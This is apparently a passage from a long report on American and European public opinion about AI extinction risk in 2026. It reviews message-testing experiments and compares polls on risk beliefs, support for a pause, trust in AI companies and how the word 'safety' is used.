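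So money and political attention for present harms did not collapse. But nobody knows how much there would have been without the talk of extinction, and some of the grants were probably under discussion before the headlines began. The experiments measured only the effect of one short reading, which may differ from the effect of hearing about extinction for years.

### Jobs and children against extinction

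Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings are a poor way to get the public to act. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The 1,063 American respondents each answered 15 questions over two days in October 2025. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from rating every message equally highly.

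Messages about jobs were the most effective, and those about children were also highly effective. Messages about weapons were modestly effective. Respondents often picked inequality and mental health as least compelling, but existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics".

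The method shows which messages beat others, but not whether any of them changes minds, because every respondent saw a mixture of messages and there was no control group. A message could rank last and still persuade people. Each theme also depended on only three messages, so one badly written message could drag down its average. In the mental health theme, removing a line about AI being "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real" raised the average to the middle of the scale.

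Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but they asked participants to choose the best of four sentences, which is much easier than doing either. Their focus groups also give a reason for caution about the winning theme, jobs. People in them cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

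A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are probably relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure does not show which readings led people to sign.

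Messages about extinction came last in both countries, which makes that result more believable. Which message came first depended on which ones were tested. The American test had no messages about the environment, so nobody knows whether messages about jobs would have beaten them there.

The founder sees the same pattern outside surveys. PauseAI's largest march, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But it is much easier for a town to block a building than for a few hundred marchers to stop an international AI race.

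Campaigners who choose messages by such scores also need to check whether the messages are true. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises a test by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents saw a political advert script saying that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says no credible research supports anything near that figure. If ITIF is right, the test measured how well a false claim wins votes, and a high score would be a reason for concern.

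### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations for the poor performance of extinction messages, none of which their survey tested.

One possible explanation for why people dismiss warnings of extinction is that they avoid reminders of death, but two observations count against it. According to terror management theory, thinking about dying makes people defensive and leads them to cling to existing beliefs, so they notice a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. Yet messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than messages about inequality, which don't. Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that stories about teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots drew intense public interest. If people avoided every mention of death, they should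 have avoided those stories too.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, meaning growth that keeps multiplying. Someone who pictures AI improving by the same amount each year will find a sudden takeover far-fetched. That could explain why people reject detailed forecasts of AI improving itself. It explains less about responses to a short message, which may not mention growth. The same mistake should also weaken warnings that AI will soon take most jobs.

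The third explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is harder with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one. This explanation fits the results best, because most people have a job or know a child, but the fit is imperfect because mental health is also personal.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a possible counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though no such war had happened. They explain its effect by pointing out that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, an abstract danger can become easier to grasp once people have seen a real event that resembles it. The problem might then be a lack of examples, which could change quickly, rather than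 a fixed aversion to the subject.

The researchers have a stake in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants AI to become a bigger political issue. One co-author works for Blue State, a campaigning agency, and another for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper recommends the kind of public campaign that such organisations run. But the researchers also write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they report that this argument does not work well on others. That makes it less likely that they wanted the extinction message to do badly.

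They hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, but message tests can't show whether it will. People who mobilise over jobs may instead ask for retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop a lab from building a model it can't control.

### Longer readings, fear and hope

A message about AI risk can be less effective than one about jobs and still be more effective than no message, so researchers have to include a comparison group that sees no message. The length of the message also seems to matter.

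In an early experiment, a single sentence about AI's dangers barely changed opinion. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message and 55% among those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity". In May 2024, other researchers gave 829 Americans a mock news article on AI's benefits and another 877 an article on its risks to jobs, health care, education and public safety. Each article was about 400 words long. A control group of 1,330 people read only a definition of AI.

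The negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the positive one raised it by 0.24. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and made readers a little less confident that science solves problems without creating new ones. The positive article did not reduce support for regulation.

These effects are large for one article, but the true effects may be slightly smaller. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so nobody was removed from it this way. Chance alone therefore no longer decided who was in which group, and the remaining readers may have been more patient than the control group. The negative article also combined several harms, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. That article dealt mostly with everyday life,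 so the results offer little evidence about messages on extinction.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes a randomised experiment that Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read an article explaining that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was purely frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as the control.

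The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". The article also raised support the most for a six-month pause on some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough that they could be due to chance.

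Johanna suggests that the hopeful article did well because it left readers thinking regulation could work. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment controlled only which article people read, not what they believed about regulation, so people who already trusted regulation may have answered both questions favourably. The experiment also used only one article per mood, so some other difference in the writing could explain the results. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the findings with caution.

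The research group AI Impacts got a much weaker response to short arguments in four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that...*. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

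One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, saying only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. That is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks only whether a message is compelling, which is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues asked.

In the first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. The sample was tiny, but because people in real disputes usually hear both sides, experiments that present only one probably overstate how much a message would change their views.

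### A Harvard audience and a group of experts

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 180 people came. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report on the 89 attendees whose answers from before and after the event they could match.

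The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

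The audience was far from typical. AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5%, although that question did not tell them to assume unimpeded development. People who attend a talk with such a title are likely to be interested already, and some may have given a higher number afterwards to be polite to the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems. They were also the two people on stage, and one of them had written the book. A better test would have assigned seats by lottery and also surveyed the people who missed out.

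*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that experts' views were also hard to change. ("P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Each read one of four randomly assigned passages: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, a warning about technology in general by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

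Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. So a few minutes' reading did not transform experts' views, but it may have had a smaller effect that the survey could not detect.

Field found that the experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But people who find the danger plausible also have more reason to read about it, which could explain the link too. The sceptics who commented on the readings seemed informed, and several objected to specific steps in the arguments, such as extending a trend line into the future.

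### Starting with problems people already have

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested a compromise message that started with present harms and ended with extinction (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences won or lost their support. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

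The script that worked began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then covered recent incidents, followed by catastrophic risks, and ended with specific remedies such as government testing and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted these measures.

The first version of the script failed when it moved from the present to the future. It cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe, and liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

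Engagious gives no number of participants and no dial scores, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For the August version, it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction and dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI had disliked. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious does not report trying the parts in a different order, so the tests show that a script that moves from the present to the future can work, but not that it works better than one that opens with extinction.

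Even in July, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wanted only those measures could have left extinction out of the message.

### Does September 2026 contradict the advice?

Weeks later, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger opened their warning with the death of everyone, which the message tests advise against, and reached a larger audience than any earlier warning about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with" such a message, but that now looks wrong.

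The more modest advice, not to lead with extinction when asking people to act, holds up better. Trippenbach and colleagues expected bold warnings to attract attention at first and be dismissed later, so a burst of attention does not refute their prediction. Voters can also think extinction is likely without making AI a priority. In a poll from before the surge, reported by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

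The tests also measured something different from what happened on X. Researchers recorded the average reaction among everyone shown a message, but a post spreads online if a small fraction of readers feel strongly enough to share it. A message can therefore reach a hundred million users even if most people are indifferent to it, which researchers couldn't predict by surveying respondents in isolation.

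The messenger may explain the difference, though the experiments support this only indirectly. The argument from expert opinion did worst of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts polls, and the executives' warnings failed with conservatives. Coxon and Hubinger were insiders criticising Anthropic, which made them harder to dismiss as salesmen. But none of these experiments compared a lab researcher's warning with the same warning from someone else.

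The AI Impacts result may also have a simpler cause. A reader of the post noticed that the argument included experts' estimate of the risk, about 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. Some participants may sensibly have moved towards the experts' estimate. By the same reasoning, Hubinger's "above 10%" might have shocked the public because of who was saying it, rather than because of the number itself.

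There is somewhat better evidence that events mattered. Engagious credits its better second round to replacing the executives with the break-in, and that was before Coxon resigned. Public awareness was also already rising. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a repeated survey asking 300 Americans to name the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction. The share who mentioned AI without prompting was 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in summer 2026. The last increase is bigger than chance would usually produce in samples of that size, and the Observatory, which campaigns on the issue, thinks faster AI progress and the summer's incidents may have caused it. The survey can't separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the news coverage about them.

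One experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give people the same extinction warning from a researcher who has just resigned, a chief executive or a campaigner, and tell half of each group about the Hugging Face break-in first. If the messenger matters most, the resigned researcher's warning should be the most persuasive, even among people not told about the break-in. If events matter most, hearing about the break-in should make all three warnings more persuasive. However, it would now be hard to find many Americans who have heard of neither such warnings nor the break-in.

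## What polls show people believe about AI risk and AI companies

Polls measure what people already think, whereas experiments measure how a message affects its readers. In September 2026, several polling firms were asking Americans about AI while warnings from inside Anthropic were getting heavy news coverage.

Pollsters measure at least three things that news reports often conflate: whether people believe AI could end humanity, how important they consider AI as an issue, and how much they trust AI companies. A person's answer to one doesn't determine their answers to the others, and someone who distrusts OpenAI may still use ChatGPT every day.

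### Four polls from September 2026

The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results of a poll conducted for Politico by Public First, a London research firm (not the American political network of the same name). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* reports the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Quinnipiac University published its own poll results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The progressive news site Common Dreams reported on a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The questions in the table follow the wording of these accounts.

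| Poll | When | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, online | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society? | Not far enough 73% |
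| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Data for Progress | Released 9 September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |

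Only the Politico and Quinnipiac questions are about human survival. The Reuters question is about the companies, and the Data for Progress question is about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the week before.

Data for Progress published its result one day after Jacob Coxon resigned, so its interviews almost certainly took place before his warning. Common Dreams presented the poll and the resignation as one story, and a reader could easily mistake the 68% for a reaction to the resignation. The 68% is better evidence that many voters already liked the idea of a pause.

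### How 17% became 63%

In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a "significant" or "moderate" risk brings the total to 63%, the figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) rounded this up to about two thirds in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

The sum is right, but respondents didn't say they felt "fear" or were "terrified". The largest group in the 63% picked "moderate", which might mean a one-in-three risk to one person and one in fifty to another. People who haven't thought much about a question also tend to choose a middle answer. A sceptical editor could use the same results to report, just as accurately and about as misleadingly, that more Americans see a moderate risk at most (48%) than see a significant one or worse (37%).

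Other pollsters have asked similar questions and got very different numbers. The table also includes a poll by the magazine The Argument that Jain reported, an October poll in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), and a YouGov survey from October 2025.

| Poll | When | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | 17% | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity |
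| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 27% | Extinction because of AI is likely |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | 33% | "High risk" of human extinction |
| YouGov | October 2025 | 53% | AI is likely to destroy humanity |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | 63% | At least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 73% | Very or somewhat concerned |

The Argument and YouGov both reported how many people think the end of humanity is "likely", and one figure is almost double the other. Part of the gap may exist because The Argument interviewed only registered voters, and small differences in the question or the answer options can easily account for the rest. Fear surely didn't halve between October 2025 and June 2026.

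Quinnipiac's figure is the highest partly because its question is the easiest to say yes to. The question includes both "could" and "potentially", and it measures concern rather than likelihood. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it.

In ABC's poll, 33% of respondents saw a high risk of AI causing extinction, but far more saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing inequality (54%). When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

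I would be cautious about relying on a single poll, but two polls agree quite well. In ABC's poll, 33% saw a high risk, and in Politico's, 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty. My best reading is that roughly a third of Americans think the danger is serious, about half of that group think it is close to certain, and many more won't rule it out.

### What happens when nobody can say "neither"

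The same problem affects the broader question of whether people like AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an NBC News poll from late February and early March found that 26% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that HarrisX found 56% favourable and 36% unfavourable in July.

A 30-point swing in five months would be extraordinary, and other evidence is against it. NBC's figures leave 28% of voters on neither side, while HarrisX's leave only 8%, evidently because NBC made it easier to give a neutral answer.

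Two polls from this autumn show the effect more clearly because they are only weeks apart. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% said positive, and the other half were not sure or did not answer. In the ABC poll, where nearly everyone chose a side, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. The negative share was 18 points higher than in the Reuters poll, and the positive share was 31 points higher. The questions differ a little, so this is only suggestive, but people without a firm view seem to lean towards AI when pressed to answer. Campaigners who quote the 57% are citing a poll that also found nearly four times as many supporters as the Reuters poll did.

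### "Pause", "slow down" and "stop"

Support for restraint is high in every poll, but how much restraint people want depends heavily on the choices they get.

Politico asked respondents whether AI development should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is good enough now, or continue because of the benefits. Respondents favored the pause by 48% to 31%, with 22% unsure. Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Within one month, support for proposals that a headline writer could call a pause ranged from 30% in the Quinnipiac poll to 68% in the Data for Progress poll.

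The different questions help explain the different results. Data for Progress described a specific bill, with a temporary pause followed by new federal rules, and people could only support or oppose it. Politico reminded people of what they might lose. Quinnipiac offered a milder cautious option, which most of the cautious respondents chose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. None of these questions measured support for the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race marches for.

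Poll wording can make one answer very hard to reject. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI "safely and responsibly" than to stay ahead of the world, while 23% put staying ahead first. Few people would say they favor irresponsible development. When Politico described the consequences of losing the race, nearly half of Trump voters said America should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report.

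By that standard, Quinnipiac's result on regulation is the most convincing. In its poll, 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% would not. Most people accepted slower development in exchange for safety standards, though they might feel differently if they could see the effect in their own wages.

### Did September change minds?

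Comparing polls with different wording can't answer this. The only fair test is the same question from the same pollster, before and after.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from 30 March, long before the Hugging Face break-in or Coxon's resignation.

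In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share of respondents who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. To judge whether the rise is a response to the news, we need to work out how much two polls would differ by chance.

The 3-point rise from August to September could be due to chance. The standard error of a percentage is the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true figure. For a share *p* of *n* people, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is about 1.4 points for September's 39% of 1,277 people. August's standard error was about 1.3 points if its sample was the same size. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.9 points. The rise is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about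 2 before they rule out chance. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in nine.

Ipsos ran two polls for Reuters in August, and the statistical significance of the rise depends on which one produced the 36%. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 people on 21–24 August, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the difference. Ipsos (2026) also interviewed 4,505 people between 29 July and 3 August. If the 36% comes from that larger poll, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and the rise is almost exactly at the conventional threshold for significance. Weighting the samples adds a little more error, and because both results are rounded, the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points.

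So the rise could be chance, and if it is real, it is small. Even on the less precise calculation, an increase of more than about 7 points is unlikely. General opinion of AI hardly changed, even though 69% of the same respondents said they had followed that month's news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

One reason may be that so many people were already worried. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported in May of that year that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% expected AI to have consequences that people ultimately couldn't control. YouGov's 53% came eleven months before Coxon posted anything. The questions differ, so the results don't form a trend, but they do show that by the time of September's warnings, most of the public had agreed with some version of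 them for years.

Opinions about AI can move quickly, though. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and a similar number in June and July, including 93% of the first group. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country did not clearly change over the same period, going from 42% to 39%.

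Many people also changed their answers about AI's effect on the country over the four months, but the averages barely moved because some became more hopeful and others less. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. A pollster who found no net change in September could have missed similar shifts.

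### A widening gap between left and right

The clearest long-term change is among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% recently. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%. Because the comparison uses only two dates, nobody can tell how much of the rise came in September.

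Other polls also found Democrats more worried than Republicans, though not on every measure. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely (17%) to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but more Harris voters (26%) than Trump voters (17%) gave the next most worried answer, that the risk was significant.

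Trump's position may be part of the explanation, since he has dismissed the warnings as a hoax and many voters follow their party's leader on subjects they don't know well. But conservatives' concern held steady, so if he has had an effect, it has been to keep that concern from growing.

### People distrust the companies but often believe the warnings

Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% have "not so much," and only 3% have a lot. The White House accord came the day before Quinnipiac published, so respondents could not have read much about it before answering. The accord leaves companies to check themselves, so a public with this little trust in their leaders was unlikely to welcome it.

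Most people who distrust AI companies don't think the talk of danger is a sales pitch. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. If the two samples are comparable, at least 48% of Americans distrust AI leaders without thinking the warnings are a marketing stunt. That combination makes some sense, because a person who expects a company to hide bad news has some reason to take it seriously when the company volunteers some.

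People can also think well and badly of the companies at once. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to encourage. Of those polled, 78% said yes to "give themselves more power", 78% to "replace human workers with AI", and 71% to scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore have said yes to both power and science.

Distrust extends to AI researchers. In 2025 the Annenberg center found that Americans rated AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, above all on prudence, because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. This criticism is more about carelessness than dishonesty, which might explain why a scientist who quits over safety is received more warmly than one who stays, although Annenberg did not test this.

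People who want outside oversight of AI companies don't have much confidence in the government's record either. In the summer Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. In the AP survey, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue.

### Experts are more hopeful than the public

In 2024, the Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to about 5,400 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap was wider for AI's effect on how people do their jobs, which 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected to be positive.

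Experts know more than the public about what AI systems can do, but that can't fully explain why their views differ. Experts' careers also depend on AI going well, and AI has so far made their skills more valuable. A call-centre worker who expects AI to make work worse may be right about call centres. The two groups agreed about regulation, with over half of each worried that the government would not go far enough.

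The gap between experts and the public is narrower on extinction, and harder to measure because pollsters usually ask the public to choose between verbal answers and ask experts for percentages. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey mentioned earlier put the risk at 5%, while the median participant in the AI Impacts polls of Americans initially put it at 11%. Those polls were small, and the expert figures predate the events of 2026, which have changed some prominent experts' minds.

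### Other countries

Politico also ran its September poll in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Between 55% and 65% in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax. An average of 12% across the six countries thought this almost certain. The American figure was 17%, so the average for the other five must be about 11%, though the share of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk was similar to that elsewhere.

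Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, says near the top that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want one, but its own figures show "about half". Its headline also claims that panic about AI is spreading around the world, which a single poll can't show without an earlier one for comparison.

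Britons were uneasy about AI well before September. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a King's College London survey from May 2026 in which 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid it, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Respondents worried mostly about work, and 57% expected widespread unemployment. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if that slowed development, so British opinion on this looks much like American opinion.

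Ipsos's annual survey of 32 countries reaches beyond the wealthy West. Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost level globally, and that a growing share of people feel both. Attitudes have changed little since they shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States, where most of the leading labs are based, and 27% for China.

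### Why people who fear AI use chatbots anyway

In June 2026 Pew published another large survey, *Americans predict AI’s impact on society*, based on interviews conducted in February. *Polls* (2026), a blog post that quotes Futurism's summary, reports that 16% of adults expected AI to be good for society over the next two decades and 40% expected it to be bad. Chatbot use had still risen, from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49%.

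Other measures of use are rising too. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of adults had tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. In the Annenberg panel, however, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in late winter to 16% in the summer, possibly because of school and work holidays.

Using ChatGPT doesn't prove that a person's fear of AI is insincere, though some people read it that way. A person who stops using it loses a useful tool and does nothing measurable to reduce the risk of extinction. The benefit of using it is immediate and personal, while the danger is shared and mostly concerns future systems. Drivers who worry about climate change are in the same position. Many people also have no real choice, because their employer has adopted the tools. In Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*,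 half of employed Americans say their workplace uses ChatGPT or something like it.

The ABC poll fits this explanation. Half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, 8 points more than said it was good for society.

Heavy users of AI have a better opinion of it overall than non-users, but they worry about as much about jobs and privacy. In the Annenberg summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected it to be bad for jobs, and 69% and 68% expected it to be bad for privacy. The survey can't show whether using AI makes people more hopeful or hopeful people use it more. Either way, the results give companies little reason to expect these worries to fade as customers get used to AI.

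### Why the fear may not decide votes

Most voters consider AI important when asked about it on its own, but few rank it among their top issues. A Fox News poll found that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

In that poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but most of them (25% of all voters) did not rank AI as a priority. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a priority, so most of the 6% who prioritised AI must have had other concerns.

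In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 21–24 August, respondents named the most important problem facing the country. The economy and jobs came first with 22%, followed by threats to democracy with 13%. AI was not among the listed answers, so it could only have been part of the 7% marked "other". This probably understates concern about AI, because Ipsos would have counted the fear that AI will put someone in the household out of work under the economy. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) covers a June poll on that fear.

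Voters who are terrified of superintelligence still have no reason to vote on it if they see no difference between the candidates. The AP survey found that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, even though 8 in 10 want the government to make keeping the technology under human control a high priority. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various policies better than Trump, AI regulation drew the most answers of "about the same" (24%).

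Others feel that nothing they do will matter. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main worry was AI taking jobs, including his own, and mentioned the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

AI may not stay a low priority for voters. Jain compares it with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans before the Supreme Court did it in 2022. By that comparison, many voters hold an opinion about AI that doesn't hurt politicians until some event makes the issue urgent. The Argument's poll predates both the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, and repeating its ranking question would be the quickest way to find out whether those events were enough to make AI urgent for voters.

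## Why developers and their critics hear the same statement differently

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A company and its critics often take opposite meanings from the same statement partly because of this distrust, and sometimes because they understand a single word differently.

### What "safety" covers

When an AI developer announces that it has tested a model for safety, its engineers may mean that the model refused to help make a biological weapon. A parent may think it means that a child can safely use the chatbot, and a campaigner against biased software may want to know whether the model treats job applicants fairly. All three could read the same test report and still disagree about whether the company kept its word.

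Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined which of these concerns OpenAI's vocabulary reflects. They collected 424 articles published between December 2015 and July 2025 on the News and Research pages of the company's website, along with 30 research publications. They used software to count how often 75 groups of related words appeared each year, then read the texts that contained any form of "ethic".

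Only 16 of the 424 OpenAI web articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a variant of it, and 11 of those did so just once. In 2024, the peak year, "ethics" and its variants appeared 7 times, "risk" 386 times, and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Only 7 of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the text.

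OpenAI wrote a little differently for academics. Of the 180 publications the researchers checked, 31 (17.2%) mentioned ethics, and two of the three that mentioned it most had outside co-authors.

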